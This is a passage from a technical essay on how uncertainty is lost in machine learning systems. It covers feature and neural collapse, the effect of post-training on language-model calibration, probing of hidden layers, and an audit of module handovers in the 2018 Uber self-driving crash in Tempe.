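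One repair is therefore to record an expert who has only the student's observations. Where that is impractical, the designer has to supply information that the demonstrations lack. Many earlier methods need access to rewards while the agent practises. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations and a prior on the cost of exploring, then derives a policy that weighs exploration against copying the expert. The designer must still specify roughly what that cost is.

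The lorry example also allows a simpler fix. The expert always swerves to the clear side, so the probability a log-loss student assigns to "left" is also its estimated probability that the left lane is clear. A planner given the penalties could use that probability to choose braking over swerving.

### Feature collapse

Log loss rewards good probabilities only on inputs like those in the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs incurs no loss for its predictions on images of mice. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use this example in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* and divide the classifier into two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and an output layer $g$ turns the features into class probabilities.

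In feature collapse, the extractor $h$ maps distinct inputs to the same features. If $h(\text{mouse}) = h(\text{cat})$, then $g(h(\text{mouse})) = g(h(\text{cat}))$ for every possible output layer $g$. Replacing or recalibrating the output layer therefore cannot make the classifier less sure about the mouse than about the cat. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks on a toy dataset and notes that test accuracy alone cannot reveal the collapse, because the networks perform equally well.

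Around 2020, researchers proposed to prevent this by making features preserve distances. The extractor should satisfy

$$L_1\,d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

for some positive $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps similar ones close. The usual way to get both is to combine residual layers, which add their result to their input, with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer's weights can stretch any vector. If a layer computes $x + r(x)$, and $r$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, then the whole layer multiplies them by something between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

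Two well-known methods build on this. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) (DDU) estimates the density of training examples in feature space and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. On a toy dataset, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that a plain network's predictions were certain even far from its training data, while a network with residual layers and spectral normalisation came close to the ideal of uncertainty that grows away from the data.

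The mathematical guarantee was weak, since ten layers with $c = 0.5$ may still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the proof does not apply to the architectures in use, and that most researchers got better results with $c$ above 1, where $1-c$ is negative and the lower bound disappears. The SNGP settings in *probly* (2026) for two standard image datasets cap $c$ at 6. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance measure is also hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images. When *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested the ingredients separately, the residual connections accounted for most of the benefit. Adding a loss term that rewarded the network for reconstructing its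 input did not prevent collapse.

### Later tests of distance-preserving features

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to grade because the correct value is normally unknown. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) took the inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generated the outputs from known random processes, so that the correct uncertainty could be computed. Of the 17 methods compared, a version of SNGP was among those whose estimates were closest to the correct values.

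They then added spectral normalisation to eight other neural network methods. It made features preserve distances better in all eight, but only four gave clearly better uncertainty estimates, whose rank correlation with the true values rose by 0.10 to 0.11. These four compute uncertainty from a single network's features. Ensembles, which measure disagreement between separately trained networks, did not improve, and one method got worse. Heavier weight decay, a standard way to restrain a network, produced at most about half the gain. The improvement closely followed distance preservation in only two of the four methods, so something else must explain it in the other two.

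Another of their experiments shows that distance from the training data can miss uncertainty. They trained on white wines and tested whether each method gave red wines higher uncertainty. The score was the probability that a random red wine gets a higher value than a random white one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the full test set, the SNGP version scored 0.976, but distance from the training data alone scored 0.982. The researchers then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. In the cases where they could compute it exactly, the true uncertainty was still 1.36 times as high for the reds, which had unusual combinations of ordinary values. The SNGP version gave the reds slightly lower uncertainty than the whites and scored 0.547, while an ensemble scored 0.666. This is a single pair of datasets with 134 wines of each colour after matching, but it suggests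 that an agent relying on feature distance will miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar things.

The evidence for SNGP from images is more favourable, though less exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that plain networks remained confident on unfamiliar types of medical image, while SNGP spread its probabilities more widely. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, with results comparable to an ensemble's for a fraction of the computation. It adds that SNGP misses the uncertainty that arises when quite different networks would fit the same data, which may partly explain why ensembles did better on the matched wines.

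### Neural collapse and calibration

Log loss produces the full distribution only if the training data contains enough varied answers for each kind of input. A training set normally contains each photograph once, with one label. A network reaches the lowest possible loss on such a set by giving each photograph's label a probability of 1, even when people would disagree about the photograph. A network large enough to fit all the labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

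Neural collapse occurs in this late stage, when the network already classifies almost every training example correctly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread as far apart as possible. Neural collapse describes familiar classes, whereas feature collapse is a worry mainly because of where unfamiliar inputs end up. An unfamiliar image could land on one of the tight clusters or in the empty space between them.

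That may be why results conflict. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that stronger neural collapse was associated with better detection of unfamiliar images but worse transfer to new tasks. In one small network, the average detection error was 83 percent for the more collapsed of two layers and 91 percent for the other. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an observation by Haas and colleagues that representations close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate.

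There is little evidence on calibration itself. Jimenez and Katzfuss measured collapse at each layer as the share of the features' variance that lies within classes. In one network, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the last layer. But in another network, trained on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, it barely changed the expected calibration error, which was 0.022 with spectral normalisation and 0.023 without. Attaching a new output layer to an earlier, uncollapsed layer of the original network reduced the error to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0 to 95.8 percent. However, only the new output layer was a Bayesian model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from avoiding collapse.

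### What post-training does to language models

Developers first train a language model with log loss to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then post-train this base model to be a useful assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which shows it good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a check.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites that report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. It also found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Evidence comparing calibration before and after post-training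 therefore comes mostly from smaller models whose base versions are public.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests on language models. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, even very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. The base version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

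Their explanation follows from the loss. Suppose a base model is right 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average log loss on those questions is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce this to 0.673. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss too.

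A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. If answer $a$ is correct with probability $p(a)$ and the model gives it with probability $q(a)$, the expected reward is $\sum_a q(a)\,p(a)$. This is highest when the model always gives the most probable answer, so the reward asks for the mode, just as classification error does. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities $q_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

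$$q(a) \propto q_0(a)\,e^{\,p(a)/\beta}$$

If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being correct, the base model gives them at those rates, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer 92 percent of the time, even though that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies that found that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's distribution in this way, while others argue that it adds new abilities.

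Moving beyond direct answers can also make models underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that reasoned step by step about school mathematics. The models' most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in too few of the 50 attempts to reflect that accuracy.

A reward can encourage calibrated confidence if it includes a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ with its answer and receives the reward $y - (c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by picking its most probable answer and stating the probability that it is right. It would still look certain under repeated sampling, because it would give the same answer each time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out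 that a model can be calibrated in its token probabilities but not in its stated confidence, or the reverse, so a developer needs to test the one that the rest of the agent will use.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward. It reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The reward is computed without checking answers against the truth, so the method presumably depends on the model being more confident when it is right, which may not hold for harder tasks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing its parameters.

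### Hidden layers can keep what the output loses

A network's hidden layers may represent uncertainty even when its training objective doesn't require it to output any. If the student that learned to drive straight at the lorry had other clues that made the left lane 75 percent likely to be clear, squared error would train it to steer 1.5 metres to the left. To do this, the network must compute something that varies with the odds, even though it outputs only one steering value. Similarly, training a network to predict the next token can lead it to form a belief state, even though the objective doesn't explicitly require one.

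Jimenez and Katzfuss found that earlier layers of image classifiers held information that the last layer had lost. They trained one network on handwritten digits and tested how well its features separated digits from pictures of clothing. On the measure used in the wine test, the last layer's features scored 0.93, and an intermediate layer's scored 1.0 without retraining.

Language models show a similar pattern in some languages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3's average calibration error was 4.6 percent in English and 23.1 percent in other languages. They then applied the model's output layer to each hidden layer to see how confident the model would be at that point. Calibration kept improving up to the final layer in English, but in most other languages it began to worsen some layers earlier.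 The researchers suspect that English-centred training shaped the final layer. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden layers can improve an agent's decisions. Their agents were post-trained Llama models that wrote commands for software tools. A small classifier estimated whether each command was correct, using the model's output probability and how closely the text decoded from each hidden layer resembled the final command. The agent then ran the command or did nothing. With a reward of 1 for a correct command and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 earned an average of 0.015 using its raw output probability, about 0.03 using two baselines that recalibrated this probability, and 0.100 using the classifier. The classifier's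 calibration error was about the same as that of the recalibrated baselines, so the gain came from telling correct commands from wrong ones more reliably.

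## Check what each module passes to the next: the case of driving

Engineers usually divide a self-driving car's software into modules. A perception module finds and labels objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. The system can lose information about uncertainty at any handover, even if each module works well. For example, a classifier in the perception module may compute a probability of 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0.4 for "pedestrian", then pass only the label "cyclist" to the prediction module.

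### How to audit the handovers

An audit goes through the pipeline one handover at a time and records four things:

- which module passes a result to which
- what form the result takes
- what information the sending module had before it produced the result
- which later decision would have changed if it had passed on more.

The form of the result determines what the next module can no longer recover.

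| Result passed on | What the next module cannot recover |
|---|---|
| A label, such as "cyclist" | How probable the other labels were |
| A box around an object | How far the object's true edges may be from the box |
| A mean path | Whether the object might take one of several separate paths |
| A probability for each label or path | Any possibility that the list leaves out |

Pipeline diagrams often omit the information a module passes to itself from one moment to the next. A tracker that keeps an object's earlier positions can work out the object's speed and direction. If it keeps only the latest position, it has to start again with each new observation.

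Engineers can replay a recording to find out which decisions would have changed. They take an alternative to which the sending module gave some probability, feed it to the rest of the pipeline as if it were the result, and see whether the car acts differently. If a parked van might be a parked lorry and the car takes the same path either way, dropping the probability did no harm. If the path changes, they can calculate the loss from passing on only the most likely result.

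A small probability can matter when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose braking needlessly has a penalty of 1, hitting a person has a penalty of 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. The car should brake whenever the probability that someone will step in front of it exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a classifier assigns 95 percent probability to a parked car and 5 percent to a person about to cross, the car should brake. But if the classifier passes only "parked car" to the planner, the planner has no reason to brake.

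### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a human operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs the software's decisions from the car's records.

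The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on the label. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

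The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the woman, who was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | none |
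| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, starts to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

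### How a new label erased the past

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as a new object. At 5.6 seconds the radar had estimated the woman's speed. At 5.2 seconds the lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as new, so it had no history from which to determine a velocity. The same thing happened at each later change. When a label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software combined that history with the goal associated with that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist might.

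Her actual positions fit neither prediction, because she was neither stationary nor following a lane. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the median, where the left-turn lanes begin. By 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, and by 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. A prediction based on all her positions, regardless of how the system labeled her, would probably have shown her crossing the road.

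The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross even if it had. Its designers had assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only from their observed velocity, and only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

### One second without braking

The software first recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or by changing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The software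 did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. This rule ignored the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

We can use the recorded speeds to estimate roughly how much the delay mattered. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once within its normal limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, because it could increase its braking only gradually. To stop in time within those limits, it had to begin braking a little over two seconds before impact. But 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was predicting that she would stay in the next lane. Given the car's braking limits, the wrong predictions probably did more harm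 than the delay. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 20 to 25 mph.

Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. But this version differed in several ways and also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

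Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

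It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras that faced the operator. Other contributing factors were that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

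The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators to watch for these pedestrians.

### How far the crash was a case of collapse

Describing the crash as a loss of uncertainty is an interpretation that the NTSB did not make. Readers can test it by applying the audit to the record.

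| Handover | What the software passed on | What it had before | Decision that might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detection to lidar detection | "other", with no velocity | an estimate of speed | whether to treat the object as moving |
| Labelling to path prediction | the latest label and the positions since it last changed | all earlier positions and labels | whether to slow down in time |
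| Path prediction to planner | "stationary" or "along the left lane" | signs that the prediction was unreliable | whether to leave more room |
| Planner to brakes | no braking for one second | a predicted collision | whether to reduce the impact speed |
| Software to operator | no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | more than four seconds of changing labels | whether the operator looked up |

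Passing on one label at a time fits the definition of collapse if the classifier had some measure of how likely the other labels were. The NTSB does not report whether it did. But the label changed more than five times in less than five seconds, which was evidence that the software could not tell what the object was. The path predictor could not use this evidence because it started over after each change.

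Discarding the tracking history is a slightly different fault, because it removed observations the software could have used to estimate the woman's velocity. Passing on a probability for each label would not have restored those observations.

Improving the handovers cannot fix the missing goal for pedestrians, because if a model gives an event zero probability, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero whatever the agent observes. The software could also predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, but only with the right label and an unbroken history. An engineer who repaired only one of these faults might therefore have seen little change.

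### Passing class probabilities to the path predictor

If a single label is a poor summary, one repair is to give the path predictor the probability of every label. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this improves driving by comparing two path predictors with the same basic design. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion, and HAICU receives these plus the probability of each class, such as car or pedestrian. Both predict several possible paths, each with a probability and a normal distribution over positions at each future moment.

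The researchers connected both predictors to the same planner. For each possible path of another vehicle, the planner calculates an ellipse that contains the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability $p$:

$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta$$

Here $y$ is a position, $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the size and shape of the spread. The number $\beta$ depends only on $p$. The planner must choose a route that stays clear of the ellipse, with a margin for the size of the two vehicles.

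The predictor's calibration affects the route. For example, with $p = 0.95$ and a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres. If the predictor doubles the standard deviation to be cautious, the radius grows to 4.9 metres and the circle may block the next lane. If the predictor halves the standard deviation, the car may pass too close.

The closed-loop test used nuPlan, a simulator benchmark in which the car's choices affect what happens next and other road users react to the car. For comparison, a third predictor assumed that every road user would keep their current velocity, with a small fixed uncertainty. The table gives results for predictions 8 seconds ahead.

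| Measure on nuPlan | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error, best of five samples (m) | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.87 |
| Average log loss | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Progress compared with an expert | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision (s) | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

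HAICU had the highest driving score even though its position errors were the largest. Shah and colleagues conclude that for a planner of this type, the quality of the whole predicted distribution matters more than the accuracy of the single best guess. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is large compared with the standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06. Its lead over constant velocity is only 0.07, with standard errors of 0.04 each, so it may be due to chance. With predictions 3 seconds ahead, the scores were closer, at 0.64 for Trajectron++, 0.72 for HAICU and 0.70 for constant velocity.

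The experiment has a serious limitation, however, because nuPlan does not provide class probabilities. In the driving test, HAICU had to work without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. The researchers had trained both predictors on another dataset that includes these probabilities, so the result may show that training with class uncertainty produces a better predictor. It cannot show the benefit of passing that uncertainty on while driving. The researchers propose adding a perception system to supply the missing probabilities.

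The calibration evidence is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers call HAICU's predictions well calibrated, mainly because they have lower log loss and a narrower spread. But log loss also rewards precision, and predictions with a narrow spread can be overconfident. On nuPlan, HAICU's expected calibration error was no better than Trajectron++'s at 8 seconds and slightly worse at 3 seconds (0.19 against 0.17). On the dataset with class probabilities, it was better at 8 seconds (0.14 against 0.16) and worse at 3 seconds (0.20 against 0.16).

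The researchers then tested the effect of the spread by multiplying every covariance matrix by a factor between one quarter and five before the planner received it. HAICU's driving score was 0.73 with no change, 0.77 with a factor of one third and 0.64 with a factor of five. They infer that HAICU's predictions were too cautious, which is plausible, but the unchanged system had scored 0.79 in the main test, so a difference of 0.04 is weak evidence. Trajectron++ never scored above 0.58.

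Shrinking Trajectron++'s ellipses may have been a weaker test than it appears. The reported spreads imply that, at 8 seconds, these ellipses typically covered about 6.5 times the area of HAICU's. Scaling by a factor of one quarter cuts their area to one quarter, which still leaves them about 1.6 times as large as HAICU's. If the scaling test used 8-second predictions, as its scores suggest, it did not separate the effect of the ellipses' size from the effect of their position and shape.

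### Better uncertainty in one module may not help the system

Even if a module passes on good probabilities, the next one may use them badly. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that judging a measure of uncertainty requires looking at the decisions that depend on it. They tested this on a driving pipeline and on a system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway.

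The runway system's detector finds possible vehicles in camera images and gives each a confidence score. Its tracker then decides whether each vehicle exists. One version of the tracker ignored the scores and checked only whether detections appeared in enough frames. Of the other three versions, the simplest used the latest score, and the other two used the mean and variance of recent scores.

The researchers made the images brighter or darker and measured how much of the brightness range each system could tolerate before its average error exceeded a limit. The tracker that ignored confidence stayed within the limit for missed objects across 93 percent of the range, and within the limit for false alarms across 80 percent. The best results among the other three were 82 and 56 percent. A tracker can do little with confidence scores if the detector misses the object altogether. However, the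 trackers that used scores tolerated more change in brightness when judged on how precisely they located objects.

Poor calibration of the detector's confidence hurt the tracker that used only the latest score more than it hurt the two that used recent history. An engineer might therefore gain more from improving the tracker than from recalibrating the detector.

In the driving pipeline, Deglurkar and colleagues calculated two measures of uncertainty from Trajectron++'s predictions: the spread of the most probable path, and how evenly the probability was divided among the possible paths. They tried each measure with a planner that kept further from other road users when uncertainty was high, and with one meant to stay closer to the centre of its lane. They scored each plan for safety, based only on the closest distance to another road user, and for overall driving, which also included progress,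 lane position and control effort. The table shows, in hundredths, how much higher each planner scored than with perfect knowledge of the nearest road user's future path, so 1.44 stands for 0.0144 and lower is better.

| Measure of uncertainty | Response to high uncertainty | Overall driving | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of most probable path | keep away from others | −0.76 | 0.38 |
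| Spread of most probable path | stay in lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Division among paths | keep away from others | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Division among paths | stay in lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The division among paths gave the best safety score with one planner and the worst with the other. With the planner that kept away from others, it also gave the worst overall driving score. Only one of the four combinations beat the planner without uncertainty on both scores.

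The formula for the lane-keeping planner helps explain its poor safety score. If $\sigma$ is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner multiplies the penalties for collisions and for missing the goal by $\sigma$, and the penalties for leaving the lane and for control effort by $1/(1-\sigma)$. When $\sigma$ is zero, the collision penalty disappears. A perfectly certain prediction that another car will cross its path therefore has no influence on the plan. The weight on the lane relative to collisions is proportional to

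$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$$

This is lowest at $\sigma = 0.5$ and rises on both sides, so between 0 and 0.5 the planner gives more weight to possible collisions as uncertainty grows, contrary to the design's purpose. Calibrating $\sigma$ better would not fix the formula. The researchers did find that this planner worked best at a value of about 0.5.

These driving tests were open-loop, meaning that each plan was scored separately and did not affect the next observation. They can't show whether a cautious plan would have given the car a better view a second later, or whether a small mistake would have grown.

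### Choosing which uncertainty to resolve

A car has limited time and computing power, so it cannot investigate every doubtful object. Chen and colleagues' system consults a slower model in the cloud when the expected improvement in the car's plan is large enough. It estimates this improvement by simulating scenes that differ in both what an object is and where it is.

Suppose the car sees an object in its lane that has a 70 percent chance of being a plastic bag and a 30 percent chance of being a concrete block. Driving straight on costs 1 if it is a bag and 50 if it is a block, while steering around it costs 3 in either case. Without more information, the car should steer around it, at a cost of 3. If it could identify the object first, it would drive on in the 70 percent of cases where it is a bag, for an average cost of

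$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$$

Identifying the object is therefore worth 1.4. If the same object were on the pavement, the classifier's uncertainty would be the same, but identifying the object would be worth nothing because the car would continue straight ahead regardless of what it was.

The estimate also has to account for time. An answer from the cloud is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the object. When there isn't enough computing power for every request, the system considers their deadlines and favours those with the greatest expected benefit. It uses the same estimate to decide whether the answer should affect the route. Meanwhile, the onboard planner keeps control of the car and avoids obstacles.

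A measure of this kind could have identified the object in Tempe as important, because a car needs a different plan for a person crossing the road than for a vehicle staying in the next lane. But this would have worked only if at least one scene showed the person crossing. If a designer had generated the scenes with Uber's original prediction rules, most would have shown an object that was stationary or following its lane, and the estimated benefit of a closer look could have been close to zero.

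### Do end-to-end networks remove the problem?

An end-to-end driving network learns to produce a planned path or driving commands directly from sensor data, without having to reduce each object to one label along the way. Training adjusts all its layers to improve the final output, so the network tends to keep information that helps with driving, such as which way an unidentified object is moving. This removes one way that uncertainty gets lost, which is passing results between modules in a format that cannot represent it.

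Overconfidence can still have other causes. A network trained with squared error to imitate human drivers may average two good paths into a bad one, as in the example of the stopped lorry. It may represent a person pushing a bicycle at night the same way as a cyclist, if the training data rarely required it to distinguish them. Its memory may also be too short to track someone who disappears behind another vehicle. And if it outputs only one path, it does not pass on any uncertainty it represented internally, so a separate emergency braking system or a human operator gets no warning.

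These faults are also harder to find in an end-to-end network. Uber's software recorded the changing labels it gave the woman, so the NTSB could trace them to a tenth of a second. An end-to-end network's log might contain only camera images, thousands of unlabelled activations and a planned path. Investigators could still replay the scene with small changes and see whether the car slowed down, but they would have to examine the activations to find where the uncertainty was lost.

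Some designs keep the modules but train them together. The driving pipeline that Deglurkar and colleagues tested comes from DiffStack, whose modules are differentiable, so errors in the final plan can help train the path predictor. Engineers can still inspect what the predictor passes to the planner. Neither Deglurkar and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues compared a modular pipeline with an end-to-end network, so their experiments don't show which would lose less uncertainty.

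## Test whether the internal state still holds the uncertainty

Uber's logs recorded every label and predicted path, so investigators could read what one module passed to the next. A network's activations have no labels, so researchers use probes to test whether the activations still hold a belief state. The result depends heavily on what they train the probe to predict.

### How to run the test

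The test needs a task simple enough for researchers to compute the correct belief after every history. They then do the following:

1. Write down the probability of each change of state and each observation, and use Bayes' rule to compute the exact belief for each history.
2. Run the trained network on many histories and record its activations at every layer.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the whole distribution from the activations, and not just the most probable state.
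4. Measure the probe's error on histories left out of the fit.
5. Repeat the fit on an untrained copy of the network, and again with the beliefs shuffled among the histories.

Researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A probe can have a high R² even when the internal state has collapsed. Suppose the robot in the two-door problem always listens three times. If all three growls come from the left, the correct belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.995. If two come from the left and one from the right, it is 0.85. If the network stores only the side with more growls, the best probe predicts 0.94 in both cases, the average belief for that side. Its R² is still 0.975, because most of the variation in belief is between left and right. But if the robot must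 now open a door or leave, it should open the right-hand door at 0.995 and leave at 0.85.

Researchers should therefore also score the probe on histories that share a best guess but differ in how strongly the evidence supports it. The R² of this probe is 0 among histories with more growls on the left.

### Why true-state labels can mislead

In larger tasks, researchers may know the hidden state but not what the correct belief would have been. They can still train a probe on the true states with log loss, and it will output probabilities. *InfoChess* (2026) uses this method to build a belief for a player in a chess variant where fog hides part of the board. A network trained on the true positions of the opponent's king outputs a probability for each square. This is a sound way to build a belief, but it can mislead as a test of whether another network already represents one, because the uncertainty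 may come from the probe.

For the network that stored only "left", log loss trains the probe to output 0.94, because the tiger is on the left in 94 percent of the cases where most growls came from that side. This output is perfectly calibrated even though the network stored no probability, because the probe learned the frequency from its labels.

A partial check is to train a second model to predict the true state from the full history. In this example, the second model could reach an average log loss of 0.183, compared with 0.229 for the probe. A gap like this means that either the activations have lost some of the evidence or the probe is too weak to extract it.

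The opposite problem arises when the activations contain an unprocessed list of growls. A powerful probe could apply Bayes' rule to the list and output the exact belief. The probe would then be computing the probability from evidence that the network had only stored. Researchers reduce this risk by using a linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights.

### Belief geometry in transformers

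Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran this test on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next token of a hidden Markov process, which has a hidden state that changes at each step and emits a token as it does so. If $\eta$ is the belief, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing token $x$ changes it to

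$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

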